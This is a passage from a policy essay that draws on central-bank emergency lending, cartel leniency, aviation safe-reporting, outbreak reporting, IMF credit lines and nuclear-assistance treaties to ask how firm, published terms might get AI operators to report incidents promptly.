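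Colliard and Gromb (2020) find that the prospect of the government joining the talks shortens the delay under some conditions and lengthens it under others. The government might add money that makes a deal easier, or the two sides might hold out for a larger contribution. Colliard and Gromb (2019) add that the government may therefore do better to commit to staying out.

This complicates the case for published rules, because a clear but harsh rule can still lengthen delay. The model concerns private settlements, but the motive may well carry over to reporting. An AI company that wants to look competent may hold back its report until it can show that everything is under control. OpenAI gave a similar explanation in the Medicare case, saying it had wanted to finish its investigation first.

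### Published terms after 2008

The Bank of England has since moved much of its emergency lending into published facilities. Under its Discount Window Facility, banks can borrow government securities against a wide range of assets, including, since April 2011, bundles of ordinary loans. They can lodge the assets in advance, which removes some of the work that held up the Northern Rock loan. The Bank also holds regular auctions of longer loans. In December 2011 it announced a further scheme that it could switch on when the whole market was under strain, and it first did so in June 2012.

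Plenderleith says that help "might or might not" have been available before the change, but that afterwards any bank meeting the conditions could get it on demand. He wanted no commitment to help outside the published facilities, because he thought constructive ambiguity was still critical to limiting moral hazard there. A bank can therefore be fairly sure of help within the published facilities, but has to guess whether it would get any beyond them.

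In 2012 this boundary left out insurers, pension funds and other firms that are not banks, although Plenderleith thought the next crisis was as likely to start among them as among banks. In January 2025 the Bank opened a facility that lets insurers, pension schemes and certain pension-related funds sign up in advance to borrow cash against British government bonds. The Bank fixes the collateral and the eligible borrowers in advance but decides when to activate the facility, and it means to do so only when the bond market is in severe trouble.

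It is hard to tell whether the British reforms have led banks to ask for help sooner. A bank that borrows early and recovers leaves little evidence, and the Bank of England does not announce at the time who has used its discount window. There is better evidence from the United States, because the Fed's window has had published, no-questions-asked terms since 2003 and researchers have its loan records.

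Armantier, Cipriani and Sarkar (2024), in *Discount Window Stigma After the Global Financial Crisis*, updated in March 2026, found that many banks borrowed overnight from other institutions at rates above the discount window's between 2014 and 2024. This was especially common among smaller banks and around market disruptions. The behaviour became common eight months before Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, and it had not faded much a year later. In the year after May 2023, small American banks paid more than the window's rate on more than half of their overnight borrowing from other institutions, by an average of 0.13 percentage points.

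On an average day during the 2023 turmoil, a bank paying more to borrow elsewhere than at the Fed's discount window already had enough collateral at the Fed to borrow about three-quarters of the money there. Lack of preparation therefore does not explain why these banks avoided the window. They were more than three times as likely to fail, while banks that used the window were less likely to fail than a typical bank. The market was therefore misled over this period in treating use of the window as a sign of weakness.

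Better terms may still have helped somewhat. In March 2020 the Fed removed the penalty, cut the rate to 0.25 per cent and offered 90-day loans, and the eight largest American banks announced that they had borrowed in order to encourage others. The number of banks with a loan outstanding rose from about one a day before the pandemic to a peak of 165, then averaged about 30 a day over the following two years. The pandemic also increased the need for cash, so we can't credit the whole rise to the new terms. The American record suggests that clear terms are not enough to end banks' reluctance to borrow, but we can't tell from it how much longer they would have waited under vague terms.

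### Secret names and public terms

The strongest argument for secrecy applies to borrowers' names, which a rescuer can withhold while publishing its terms in full. According to the American Economic Association, Ben Bernanke argued in 2009 that naming borrowers during the crisis would have undermined the lending. Anbil concluded from her evidence that a facility that never revealed its borrowers would reduce stigma.

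Secrecy about banks' condition may also calm depositors. In 1933 New York's state regulator stopped publishing the balance sheets of the banks it supervised, while the federal regulator kept publishing those of national banks. *Information Management in Times of Crisis* (Anderson and Copeland, 2019) found that the state banks lost significantly fewer deposits that year than the national banks. The difference disappeared in 1934, after federal deposit insurance began, so secrecy seems to matter most where depositors are uninsured.

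If rescues stayed secret forever, nobody could check whether a rescuer had followed its own rules. American law now requires the Fed to name discount window borrowers after two years. Britain adopted a procedure in which the chancellor tells two committee chairs about any emergency loan the government has guaranteed, then reviews with the governor every three months whether to tell the public. A bank that borrows from the Fed still has to worry about what people will think in two years, but by then it should have recovered or closed.

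Keeping borrowers' names secret also weakens a deterrent. Plenderleith called stigma an important safeguard against moral hazard, because managers who fear being seen to borrow will try harder to avoid needing to. But that fear also makes them delay asking for help. A rescuer that hides borrowers' names to get earlier requests has to find another way to keep managers careful, such as a fee, closer supervision or losses for shareholders.

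An AI rescuer could not keep its reporters' names as secret as a central bank can keep its borrowers'. Depositors can be safe without knowing that their bank has borrowed, but a hospital under attack from an AI system needs to know which system it is and what it does. The rescuer could identify the operator only to the people who must act on the warning, and publish the name later. It would have to state that restriction in its terms beforehand, because a promise of confidentiality can't affect an operator's decision to report if the operator learns of it afterward.

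## Automatic and discretionary terms for those who come forward

A bank that asks its central bank for a loan has usually broken no law, but an AI operator that reports an incident may be admitting that it skipped a test or ignored a warning. The operator therefore risks punishment as well as lost trust. Regulators of pollution, price-fixing and aviation have faced this problem for decades, and most have responded by giving lighter treatment to those who come forward. Some set the lighter treatment by rule and others left it to officials' discretion, while American cartel prosecutors have tried each in turn.

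### When it pays to confess

Kaplow and Shavell worked out the basic condition for self-reporting in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). A wrongdoer who stays silent pays the full penalty, s, only if the authority examines it, which happens with probability p. One who reports pays a smaller penalty, r, for certain. A wrongdoer will therefore report if r is no more than p × s. With a full penalty of 100 and a one-in-five chance of examination, silence costs 20 on average, so a firm reports if the reduced penalty is 20 or less.

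The example below uses invented numbers for 1,000 firms, of which 100 have broken a rule.

| | No lighter penalty | Reporters pay 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms left to inspect | 1,000 | 900 |
| Inspections, at one in five | 200 | 180 |
| Breaches the authority learns of | 20 | 100 |
| Total penalties paid | 2,000 | 2,000 |

A firm deciding whether to break the rule expects to pay 20 either way, so it is as careful as before. The authority carries out 20 fewer inspections and learns of every breach. It must still carry out the other 180, even though they will find no breaches, because firms report themselves only for fear of being inspected.

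A penalty of 10 for reporters would bring in the same reports but weaken caution, because a firm that gains 15 from breaking the rule would go ahead. Kaplow and Shavell note that the same reasoning applies to accidents, where a firm can only reduce the risk of harm. If a careless firm has a one-in-ten chance of an accident, a reporting penalty of 20 gives it a reason to spend up to 2 on preventing one, compared with 1 under a penalty of 10.

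Two complications would probably matter for AI. Inspectors make mistakes, and if they overlook half the breaches they examine, the expected penalty for silence falls to 10 and the penalty for reporting must fall to match. A firm can also admit a minor breach to hide a serious one. In Kaplow and Shavell's fuller model, the authority does not inspect those who admit the worst offence but still inspects some of those who admit a minor one. If the penalty for reporting the minor offence is 5, it should inspect about 16 per cent of the firms that report it. A firm hiding a serious breach behind a minor one would then pay 5 plus a 16 per cent chance of another 95, an expected total of about 20, the same as for staying silent.

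This assumes that the firm knows what penalty it will face if it reports. If officials decide afterwards whether to charge a firm that reports 10 or the full 100, the firm will stay silent once the chance of the full penalty exceeds one in nine. The usual discount can therefore be generous and still bring in no reports. A risk-averse firm would stay silent at an even lower chance of the full penalty. Kaplow and Shavell count the replacement of an uncertain penalty with a certain one as an advantage of self-reporting, and discretion removes much of that advantage.

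In *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement*, Innes (1999) adds a benefit that matters more for early warning. Firms that report always repair the damage when doing so is worthwhile, while silent firms do so only if the authority catches them. Suppose each of the 100 breaches is a leak that will do 30 of damage unless the firm spends 5 to fix it. Without reports, 80 leaks go unrepaired, at a net loss of 2,000. Innes also points out that stiffer penalties for silent firms cost the government nothing and let it inspect less. In the example, raising the full penalty from 100 to 200 would halve the inspections needed.

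The duty to repair makes reporting more expensive, though. A firm that reports always pays the repair cost of 5, whereas a silent firm pays it one time in five. Silence now costs 21 on average, so the penalty for reporting can be at most 16 before silence becomes cheaper.

### What happened when leniency for cartels became automatic

A cartel is a group of firms that secretly agree to fix prices or divide up customers. In 1978 the US Justice Department offered to spare a member that confessed before an investigation began, but prosecutors kept substantial discretion over each case. The policy drew about one application a year and uncovered no international cartels, according to *Cornerstones of an Effective Leniency Program* (Hammond, 2004), a speech by the department's director of criminal antitrust enforcement.

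In August 1993 the department made leniency automatic for the first firm to confess before an investigation, provided it met the published requirements. By 2004 the application rate had risen nearly twenty-fold. Hammond attributed this largely to the removal of prosecutors' discretion. His office had to "swallow hard" over some applicants it would rather have prosecuted, but he thought uncertainty about who qualifies "will kill an amnesty program".

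Hammond was defending his own programme, and the department made other changes in 1993 when it made leniency automatic. It also allowed some firms to qualify after an investigation had started, and it protected employees who confessed along with their company. Congress had raised the maximum fine for companies from $1 million to $10 million in 1990, and prosecutors began pursuing international cartels at about the same time. Both changes made silence riskier. Applications also didn't rise immediately, because lawyers and companies took some time to trust the new policy, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's 2000 speech *Detecting and Deterring Cartel Activity Through Effective Leniency Program*.

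Applications are in any case a poor measure of success, because nobody knows how many cartels stay hidden. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, addressed this by working out how discoveries should change over time if a policy works. In a simple hypothetical example, there are 100 secret cartels, the authorities find 10 a year and 10 new ones form each year. A better policy then doubles the share they find and cuts new cartels to 6 a year. Discoveries jump to 20 in the first year, then decline as fewer cartels remain to find, falling below 10 in the seventh year and eventually settling at 6.

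Miller applied the model to 20 years of American cases and found a pattern consistent with better detection and fewer new cartels. According to Frisch's master's thesis on leniency, discoveries rose significantly right after the 1993 change and later fell below their earlier level. Miller controlled for economic growth and the prosecutors' budgets, but the data cover only one country, so some other event of the early 1990s could explain part of the pattern.

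Levenstein and Suslow's *Price-Fixing Hits Home* (2015) covers a longer period and finds less evidence that the stronger policy worked. It includes every federal price-fixing case from 1961 to 2013, more than 500 cartels. The policy had no significant effect on how soon cartels broke up, though there was some evidence linking it to fewer new ones. Neither study could observe cartels that prosecutors never caught.

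The European Commission made a similar change, which gives a second test. Its 1996 notice offered reduced fines but did not guarantee the size of the reduction. From 19 February 2002, the first firm to report a cartel before an investigation opened was guaranteed to pay no fine. In *The Dynamics of Leniency Application and the Knock-on Effect of Cartel Enforcement*, Zhou (2016) found that under the 1996 notice a member had come forward before the investigation in only 24 per cent of detected cartels. The rate nearly tripled after the change. The increase occurred only in applications made before an investigation, which were the ones the new guarantee covered.

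That is fairly good evidence for certainty, although the 2002 notice also cut the discounts for firms that came second or later, which gave each cartel member more reason to be first. Other research on Europe is mixed. Frisch reports that two studies, mainly of the 1996 notice, found no sign that it broke up or deterred cartels. Borrell et al. compared countries that adopted leniency programmes at different times and found that the programmes broke up existing cartels at first and discouraged new ones later.

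Most confessions still come late. Of the 338 applications in Zhou's European data, 54 per cent arrived after the Commission had opened its investigation, and he cites an estimate of 80 to 90 per cent for the United States. On average, about 32 weeks passed between one cartel member's application and the next, which is slower than the race officials like to describe. Among firms that belonged to cartels with overlapping members, 44 per cent of applications came within six months of a raid on a related cartel. A raid raises p in the formula. Automatic terms seem to work best on firms that already think they are about to be caught.

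An AI operator lacks one source of that fear. Every cartel has several members who know the secret, and only the first to confess goes free. An operator may be the only party that knows about its incident, apart from its own staff. Staff can also create that fear. The Justice Department offers leniency to individuals who report on their own, so a company that hides a cartel must worry that an employee will report first. Hammond says that few individuals apply and that the offer is valuable mainly because it prompts companies to apply.

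Since 2007, firms in the Dutch scheme have been able to ask for a "marker", which holds their place in the queue for a limited time while they gather evidence. A marker for AI incidents would encourage operators to report before they finish investigating, which OpenAI did not do in the Medicare case. In 2014 the Dutch authority made immunity available to the first applicant even after an investigation has begun, and Frisch worries that this encourages firms to wait.

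By 2019 American and European lawyers were debating whether leniency would remain the main source of cartel cases (CPI Antitrust Chronicle, 2019). A fall in applications is hard to interpret because, as Miller's model explains, it could mean fewer cartels or less trust. Some defence lawyers think trust has declined. Hellings (2023), in *Disconnect Between DOJ Antitrust Division Prosecutors and Criminal Antitrust Bar*, complained of "significant uncertainty" about the prosecutors' intentions and cited at least two cases in which prosecutors indicted people who believed that cooperating would protect them. If she is right, officials made the rule uncertain again even though it had been published for thirty years.

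### Other corporate crime

Outside antitrust, the Justice Department has moved towards certainty more slowly. For years, its fraud and bribery policies promised only a presumption that prosecutors would not charge companies that reported themselves. CPI Antitrust Chronicle's *White Collar Defense* (2023) described that year's changes as an effort to be more transparent and predictable.

In May 2025 the department's Criminal Division replaced the presumption with a commitment not to prosecute a company that reports voluntarily, cooperates fully and puts things right promptly, if there are no aggravating circumstances. The company must still give up its illegal profits and compensate victims. Matthew Galeotti, who led the division, said the aim was to give companies a clear path to avoiding prosecution and let them know the outcome beforehand. In March 2026 the department adopted a common policy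 along these lines for its other criminal cases, except cartel cases, which stayed under the older leniency programme.

The new terms still depend on prosecutors' judgement about what counts as full cooperation and which circumstances are aggravating, so a company can't be sure how it will be treated. Serious cases, where a company most needs reassurance, are the most likely to fall outside the guarantee. It is too early to tell whether the change has brought in more reports.

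The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates American derivatives markets, chose a middle course between automatic and discretionary terms. In February 2025 it published a scale of discounts that can take up to 55 per cent off the final penalty for exemplary cooperation and repair, according to Compliance Week's *All remediation articles*. Officials still decide how good a firm's conduct was, but the firm knows the largest discount it can get.

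### Pilots and the ten-day rule

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Dulles airport, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots but had no channel for warning other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the following year. It soon asked NASA to receive the reports, because pilots were unlikely to admit mistakes to the agency that licensed and disciplined them.

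The programme makes two promises to pilots, air traffic controllers and others who report. NASA removes names and identifying details before it shares a report, and regulations bar the FAA from using reports to punish people. If the FAA learns of a violation by some other route, it may still record the violation, but it will not fine the person or suspend their licence if they meet these conditions:

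- They sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they learned or should have learned of it.
- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the person was unfit to hold the licence.
- The FAA has not found them in violation in the previous five years.

A pilot can check most of this list in a few minutes without a lawyer. The deadline also removes the option of waiting to see whether anyone noticed. Under a ten-day rule, OpenAI would have lost its protection in the Medicare case about two weeks before it wrote to the agency.

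The exclusions limit how much of this an AI regime could copy. The promise excludes accidents because investigators already look into them and need names. Many of the AI incidents that other states most want to hear about would count as accidents or worse. Removing names is also easier in aviation than in AI, since a warning about a confusing chart is just as useful without the pilot's name.

Requiring that the violation be inadvertent guards against a problem that Stafford's *Self-policing in a Targeted Enforcement Regime* identifies in environmental law. Treating firms more gently when they police themselves leads them to repair and disclose more accidental violations, but under some conditions they substitute self-policing for deliberate compliance. A pilot who knowingly breaks a rule gets no benefit from NASA's programme. It would be harder to tell whether an AI developer had an accident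 or knowingly took a risk.

### Countries that report outbreaks

A government that reports a disease outbreak fears that other countries will stop buying its goods and close their borders to its people. It usually has no penalty to fear. International health rules require it to tell the World Health Organization (WHO) of a potential international emergency within 24 hours of assessing it, but nobody can fine it for failing to report.

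Anup Malani and Ramanan Laxminarayan (2011), in *Incentives for Reporting Infectious Disease Outbreaks*, model this as a game between a country with private evidence of an outbreak and trading partners who must guess whether there is one. A country that reports loses trade but receives medical aid. A country that stays silent may avoid the losses, unless the news gets out. Of these models, this one is closest to the AI question because it includes help for those who report.

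In an invented example, a report costs a country 10 in lost trade and brings aid worth 4. If the country says nothing, there is a 30 per cent chance that outsiders find out, and it then loses 14.

| | Average cost of reporting | Average cost of silence |
|---|---|---|
| Aid worth 4 | 6 | 4.2 |
| Aid worth 6 | 4 | 4.2 |
| Aid worth 4, and partners restrict trade with silent countries they suspect | 6 | 6.3 |

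In the first row the country hides the outbreak. It would report if it were offered more aid, or if it faced trade restrictions based on suspicion alone, which cost it 3 here even if nobody confirms the outbreak. Malani and Laxminarayan draw attention to this second effect because people often assume that every sanction discourages reporting. The country's choice depends on how much worse it fares after reporting than after keeping quiet.

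They also warn that better tests may not bring more reports, because trading partners take a report based on a reliable test more seriously and may restrict trade more severely. News from doctors, journalists and other informal sources is less likely to discourage governments from reporting, because it reaches trading partners whether or not governments report.

South Africa's experience shows how quickly losses can follow. On 24 November 2021 it told the WHO about a new coronavirus variant, soon named Omicron. The next day Britain announced it was suspending flights from South Africa and five nearby countries, and within days the United States, the European Union and others had also imposed restrictions. The WHO had advised against hasty travel bans, and Dutch laboratories later found the variant in samples taken before Britain acted. South Africa's foreign ministry said the bans punished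 the country for its skill in sequencing the virus. Britain lifted its restrictions in mid-December and the United States at the end of the month.

Governments had reacted this way before. During the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, nearly a quarter of the WHO's member states imposed travel bans or other measures that went beyond its advice, according to the panel that reviewed its response in 2015. There is less evidence about how such bans affect later reporting. South Africa reported promptly although it had seen how governments treated other countries, and it kept publishing its data afterwards. A government with weaker laboratories or less independent scientists might have been less willing to report, but the case can't establish that.

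It does show who would have to make a promise before a reporter could rely on it. A prosecutor who offers leniency controls the penalty. The WHO could not protect South Africa from flight bans, because dozens of governments each made their own decision. An AI body could promise to send engineers to a state that reports an incident, but it couldn't stop other states from banning that state's AI products unless those states had already agreed not to.

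### A lighter penalty is not the same as help

Leniency waives a penalty that the authority would otherwise impose. It offers nothing to an operator in a country with no penalties for AI incidents, and an international body with no power to fine has nothing to waive. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) can recommend safe harbours for outside evaluators because California has laws that they need protection from.

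Leniency also can't reduce a penalty below zero. Suppose outsiders have only a 2 per cent chance of discovering an AI incident, and the full penalty is 100. The expected penalty for staying silent is 2. If reporting would cost the operator 5 in lost customers and lawsuits, it is better off silent even with a complete pardon. It would gain by reporting only if it also received help worth more than 3. Kaplow and Shavell mostly set rewards for reporters aside because authorities rarely pay them, though they accept that rewards could improve matters further. In their model, the authority can instead keep the expected penalty, p × s, high enough through inspections and heavy penalties. Both would probably be weak in an international AI regime.

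Help can partly replace leniency even where penalties exist. In the earlier leak example, firms would report only if the penalty was 16 or less, because they had to pay 5 for repairs. If the authority paid for the repairs of firms that reported, they would accept a penalty of up to 21. Similarly, if an AI rescuer sent engineers to contain an incident, a regulator could charge the operator more, which would preserve some of the operator's caution.

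Leniency takes few resources to grant at the time, however many people ask for it, so a prosecutor can promise it to the first to confess in every case, whereas a promise to send engineers needs a limit. Leniency also appeals mainly to those at fault, while help appeals to those who can't cope alone. A capable developer that had been careless would want leniency and might not need help, but a hospital that had done nothing wrong would want help rather than leniency.

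Almost all the evidence that automatic terms bring people in sooner comes from leniency. The formula's logic also applies to help, since an operator has to discount any benefit it isn't sure of getting. But if most operators think they can manage on their own, a firm promise of engineers might attract far fewer reports than a firm promise of immunity.

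## Rescue terms between states: credit lines, swap lines and automatic payouts

Rescues between states resemble what an AI rescuer would offer more closely than leniency schemes do, because they involve money, experts or equipment. States have tried many kinds of promise, from a payout decided by formula to a treaty that lets any government refuse.

| Scheme | Who can get help | Who decides once the crisis comes | Who has used it |
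|---|---|---|---|
| IMF Contingent Credit Lines, 1999–2003 | Countries with sound policies | The IMF's board | Nobody |
| IMF Flexible Credit Line, since 2009 | Countries with very strong policies | The country, once it has a line | At least seven countries have held one, and one has borrowed |
| Federal Reserve standing swap lines | Five central banks | In practice, the borrowing central bank | All five have access, with heavy use in 2020 |
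| Federal Reserve temporary swap lines | Central banks the Fed chooses | The Fed | The same nine in 2008 and 2020 |
| European Central Bank (ECB) Transmission Protection Instrument, since 2022 | Euro countries that meet four criteria | The ECB's governing council | Nobody in its first three years |
| World Bank pandemic insurance, 2017–2020 | The poorest countries | A formula | 64 countries, once |
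| Nuclear Assistance Convention, since 1987 | Any member state | Each state that receives a request | Several states, mostly after small accidents |

### The credit line nobody wanted

In 1997 and 1998, crises in Asia and Russia led investors to pull money out of emerging markets, including countries with sound policies. The IMF responded in 1999 with the Contingent Credit Lines, which promised loans to well-run countries if a crisis elsewhere spread to them.

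The IMF's *Review of Contingent Credit Lines* (2003) describes how these credit lines worked. A country had to apply while its markets were calm, and the IMF's Executive Board, which represents the member states, judged its policies. If a crisis hit, the board met again to check that the cause was largely outside the country's control. It would then normally release a third of the money, and a later review would set conditions for the rest. The line expired after a year unless the country renewed it.

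No country applied. In November 2000 the IMF made the loans cheaper and the second board review simpler. Its staff then assessed 15 countries and thought seven might qualify, but only two strong candidates showed any interest. Mexico came closest to applying but dropped the idea, partly because it feared the line would push up its already strong currency. The scheme expired in November 2003. According to the IMF (2003), support for extending it fell well short of the required 85 per cent of votes.

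Countries had feared that investors would take an application as a sign of hidden trouble. The IMF called this the "entry problem". It assessed a country formally only when the country applied, so investors learned something new from an application. The "exit problem" was the fear of losing the credit line later. Suppose a line saves a country 0.2 a year in interest, but losing it would frighten investors and cost 3. If the chance of losing it each year is more than about one in fifteen, the country does better never to apply.

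The second board review weakened the offer further, because a country had to accept both risks without being sure of getting the money. The bank in the earlier example is in a similar position when it waits because its central bank might refuse.

IMF staff suggested regularly assessing all the likely countries and publishing a list of those that qualified, so that no country would have to apply to find out whether it did. Many board members objected that investors would punish the countries left off. Removing a country whose policies were getting worse would have been hard too, because the removal could start the flight of money that the IMF was trying to prevent. The staff also considered purely numerical criteria, which would have let investors see changes coming and made lobbying pointless, but decided that no set of numbers could fit such different economies.

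### Moving the decision before the crisis

The IMF dropped the second review when it created the Flexible Credit Line in March 2009. A country with a line can draw the whole amount at any time by telling the IMF that it has an actual need, and the IMF attaches no policy conditions. This largely avoids the time-inconsistency problem, because the IMF makes its decision before the crisis comes. However, a country with a two-year line must pass another review after the first year to keep its right to draw.

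The IMF's *Flexible credit line (FCL)* (2023) lists nine criteria, including sustainable public debt, low inflation, sound banks and honestly reported data. A country does not have to do well on all of them, but a significant weakness in one would generally rule it out unless something else made up for it. So a country can read the criteria and still be unsure whether it qualifies.

The IMF keeps credit line applications secret until they succeed. Under its *Flexible Credit Line and Short-Term Liquidity Line* (2025), a guidance note for staff, a country should first approach the IMF in confidence, because failing to qualify could hurt it in the markets. Staff assess the country privately, and the board discusses the assessment informally before any formal vote. If news of the request leaks, staff normally refuse to comment. Once the board approves a line, the IMF expects to publish the full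 assessment, since much of the line's value comes from showing investors that the country qualified.

First approval takes at least several weeks under normal procedures, but drawing the money afterwards takes only days. Under the guidance, if a country makes a request close to an election, staff should ask the candidates to promise to keep the policies that qualified it for the credit line.

Mexico has used the IMF's Flexible Credit Line longest. Reuters' *IMF approves fresh, smaller $24 billion credit line for Mexico* (2025) reports eleven lines since 2009, which have shrunk from a peak of about $88 billion. Chile got its fourth in August 2026, worth about $11.8 billion, according to the IMF's *Request for an Arrangement under the Flexible Credit Line* (2026). Morocco and Costa Rica have smaller ones. Under the published fee scale, Chile pays roughly $28 million a year for a credit line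 it does not intend to draw on.

Chile has cut its line at each renewal, from 1,000 per cent of its IMF quota (its financial share in the Fund) to 500 per cent. Poland and Peru also reduced theirs before giving them up. Gradual reduction is the IMF's main remedy for the exit problem. Countries with large lines must explain in advance when they would expect to reduce or give them up, so that a smaller line does not surprise investors. Since a 2023 reform, countries with precautionary lines of up to 200 per cent of quota need not plan to leave.

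The remedy works for countries that leave by choice. Colombia, the only country to have borrowed under a Flexible Credit Line (in December 2020), later lost access to one. On 26 April 2025, a year into a two-year line, the IMF (2025) announced that Colombia would continue to qualify only after two further reviews. Former finance minister Mauricio Cárdenas called the suspension "the worst message for financial markets" in IntelliNews' *IMF suspends Colombia's flexible credit line amid fiscal concerns*. Colombia cancelled the line that October. Investors were already worried about its budget deficit, so it is hard to tell how much harm the suspension itself did.

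In 2020 the IMF added the Short-term Liquidity Line, a smaller loan that a qualifying country can draw, repay and draw again within a year. The IMF can offer it to one country or several at once, so no country has to be seen asking first. Only Chile has taken one, in May 2022, and it switched to a Flexible Credit Line three months later because it wanted more money and cover against more kinds of shock. The IMF's *The 2025 Review of the Short-Term Liquidity Line* (2025) estimates that the short-term line cut Chile's borrowing costs by 0.15 to 0.2 percentage points relative to similar countries, though other policy changes may explain part of this. The IMF will let the facility lapse on 14 April 2027.

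Demand for the two newer lines has been modest, although they removed most of the doubt about whether countries would get the money. They exclude the countries most likely to need a rescue. An AI scheme built the same way would promise help only to the most careful operators, and the rest might report little.

### Dollars for some central banks

Banks outside the United States borrow and lend a great deal in dollars, which their own central banks cannot create. Under a swap line, the Federal Reserve gives a foreign central bank dollars in exchange for that country's currency. The foreign central bank lends the dollars to its banks and bears the loss if one of them fails to repay. It later reverses the exchange with the Federal Reserve at the original rate and pays interest.

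The Fed has standing swap lines with the central banks of Canada, Japan, the euro area, Britain and Switzerland. Smaller central banks must instead pledge US government bonds they already own to borrow dollars, as Chiacu and Jones explained for Reuters in April 2026. This arrangement turns one kind of reserve into another, so it helps only countries that saved beforehand.

In 2008, and again in March 2020, the Fed also opened temporary lines for the same nine other central banks, including those of Brazil, Mexico, South Korea and Australia, and let the lines expire afterwards. These nine can now reasonably guess that they would get lines in the next crisis, even though the Fed has promised them nothing. For most other countries, the Fed's policy is close to constructive ambiguity. The IMF's 2025 review rates swap lines as fast and cheap but hard to predict, because the lending central bank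 decides who gets one and whether to renew it.

There is little sign of stigma among central banks with standing swap lines, probably because nobody has to apply in a crisis and the other members are all strong. Other governments want to join them. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, several Gulf and Asian countries asked Washington for swap lines. The trade minister of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Thani Al Zeyoudi, told a conference, "It is an elite matter. It is not about bailing out," according to Fortune (2026). As of mid-June, the UAE and the United States had not reached a deal.

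It was also unclear who would decide. A line from the Fed would have to go through its seven governors and the president of the New York Fed, so The National (2026) considered a line from the US Treasury more likely. The Treasury has its own fund for this, and in 2025 used it to supply dollars to Argentina, whose government was friendly to Washington and facing elections. Axios' *Why Gulf countries are seeking dollar help* (2026) describes the Gulf requests as more about politics than finances. A rescuer with no published terms can easily favour its friends, and a government that has poor relations with the rescuer has less reason to confide in it.

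The UAE did ask early, though. It inquired informally about a lifeline in case the war's effects got worse, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg (Treasury & Risk, 2026). So vague terms do not always delay a request. But the UAE had large dollar reserves and could withstand the publicity when the inquiry reached the press, and a weaker country might have kept quiet.

### Published criteria, unpublished trigger

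On 21 July 2022 the ECB raised interest rates for the first time in eleven years. Higher rates can make investors less willing to lend to heavily indebted governments such as Italy's, so borrowing costs rise much more in some euro countries than in others. On the same day the ECB announced the Transmission Protection Instrument. It allows the ECB to buy a government's bonds, with no limit set in advance, to counter market movements that it considers "unwarranted" and "disorderly".

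The ECB published four criteria for the governments it would help. A government must comply with the European Union's budget rules, have no severe economic imbalances, have sustainable public debt, and follow sound policies, including those it promised in return for money from the EU's pandemic recovery fund. But the governing council treats the criteria as an input to its decision and can adjust them. The council also decides whether a market movement is disorderly, and it has not published an interest-rate gap that would oblige it to act.

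The ECB has a good reason not to publish a fixed threshold. If it promised to step in whenever Italy paid 2.5 percentage points more than Germany, investors could sell Italian bonds until they reached that gap, knowing that the ECB would then buy. A government could also borrow more freely, knowing the most it would have to pay. Without a threshold, however, nobody knows quite what the promise covers. When France called a surprise election in June 2024, its borrowing costs rose, and the ECB's chief economist, Philip Lane, said that this was not disorderly. The next month the EU began a formal procedure against France for its budget deficit. A country under that procedure can still qualify for the ECB's help if it acts on the EU's recommendations.

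The instrument avoids the entry problem because governments do not have to apply. An earlier ECB scheme, from 2012, required governments to sign up to a rescue programme with conditions first, and none did. Fear of the conditions may have deterred them as much as stigma did. It is hard to judge either scheme by how much the ECB bought, because a believable promise can calm investors enough that the ECB never has to buy anything.

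The ECB can act without an application because it sees bond prices every minute, whereas a rescuer in an AI incident would usually have to wait for a report.

### The pandemic bonds that paid late

During the Ebola epidemic that began in West Africa in 2013, money arrived months too late to do the most good. The World Bank designed the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility to pay out automatically in the next such emergency. In 2017 it sold $320 million of bonds and arranged another $105 million of cover through similar contracts. Investors earned high interest, which donor governments helped to pay. If an outbreak met the published conditions, some or all of the investors' money would go to the world's poorest countries.

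For a coronavirus, the conditions were roughly these:

- Twelve weeks had passed since the outbreak began.
- At least 250 people had died, with larger payments for higher totals.
- At least 20 people had died in each of two or more countries.
- Cases were still growing in the poorest countries.

The World Health Organization declared COVID-19 an international emergency on 30 January 2020. The twelve weeks ended in late March, and on 17 April the firm that ran the calculation confirmed that the outbreak had met every condition. By then more than two million people had tested positive worldwide. Over the following months the facility paid about $196 million, its maximum for a coronavirus, to 64 countries, an average of about $3 million each.

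The conditions also depended on confirmed cases and deaths. Poor countries could test few people, so their outbreaks could look smaller than they were. Tying aid to reported cases might have given governments a reason to report them, but no single government could trigger a payment by reporting early.

The automatic insurance had earlier paid nothing for an Ebola outbreak that killed more than 2,200 people in the Democratic Republic of Congo between 2018 and 2020, because too few people died in any second country. Olga Jonas, a former World Bank economist, argued in 2019 that the bonds were designed to fail. The facility also had a smaller pot of cash that officials could release at their discretion, and they sent about $60 million of it to Congo.

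The conditions were strict because investors will insure a risk only if they can estimate it, and they want a measure that neither the World Bank nor the countries can manipulate. Looser conditions would have led to more frequent payouts, and donors would have had to pay higher interest. The World Bank let the bonds expire in July 2020 and did not replace them.

### A duty to warn without a duty to help

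In April 1986 the Soviet Union acknowledged the Chernobyl disaster only after Swedish monitors had picked up the fallout. Five months later governments adopted two treaties in Vienna. The first, on early notification, requires a state to immediately warn any country that might be affected by a radioactive release from its territory. The second covers assistance and has 131 parties, including several international organisations, according to the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident*.

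The *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), as published by the Centre for International Law, lets any member ask the others for help, whether or not the accident began on its territory. Victims can therefore ask as well as the state at fault. Each state that receives a request must "promptly decide" whether it can help and on what terms. It can refuse, offer help free or charge for it.

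The treaty settles many details that could otherwise delay a rescue. Every member keeps a contact point open at all hours. Members tell the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) which experts and equipment they could lend, and on what financial terms. The requesting country stays in overall charge on its own territory, and both sides must keep confidential information secret and use it only for the rescue. Unless it has opted out, the requesting country cannot sue the helpers for accidental damage and must compensate them if their staff are hurt. These terms make it easier for a state to agree to help, but they do not oblige it to.

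States have used the arrangement mostly for accidents with radioactive sources in industry and medicine. In December 2005 a worker at a building site in Chile picked up a stray source and suffered severe burns. Chile asked the IAEA for help, and a French military hospital was treating him by the end of the month. Helping in a case like this is easy because the patient needs one hospital bed and the accident threatens nobody else. A large accident would be a much harder test of the treaty, because neighbouring states might want to keep their experts at home.

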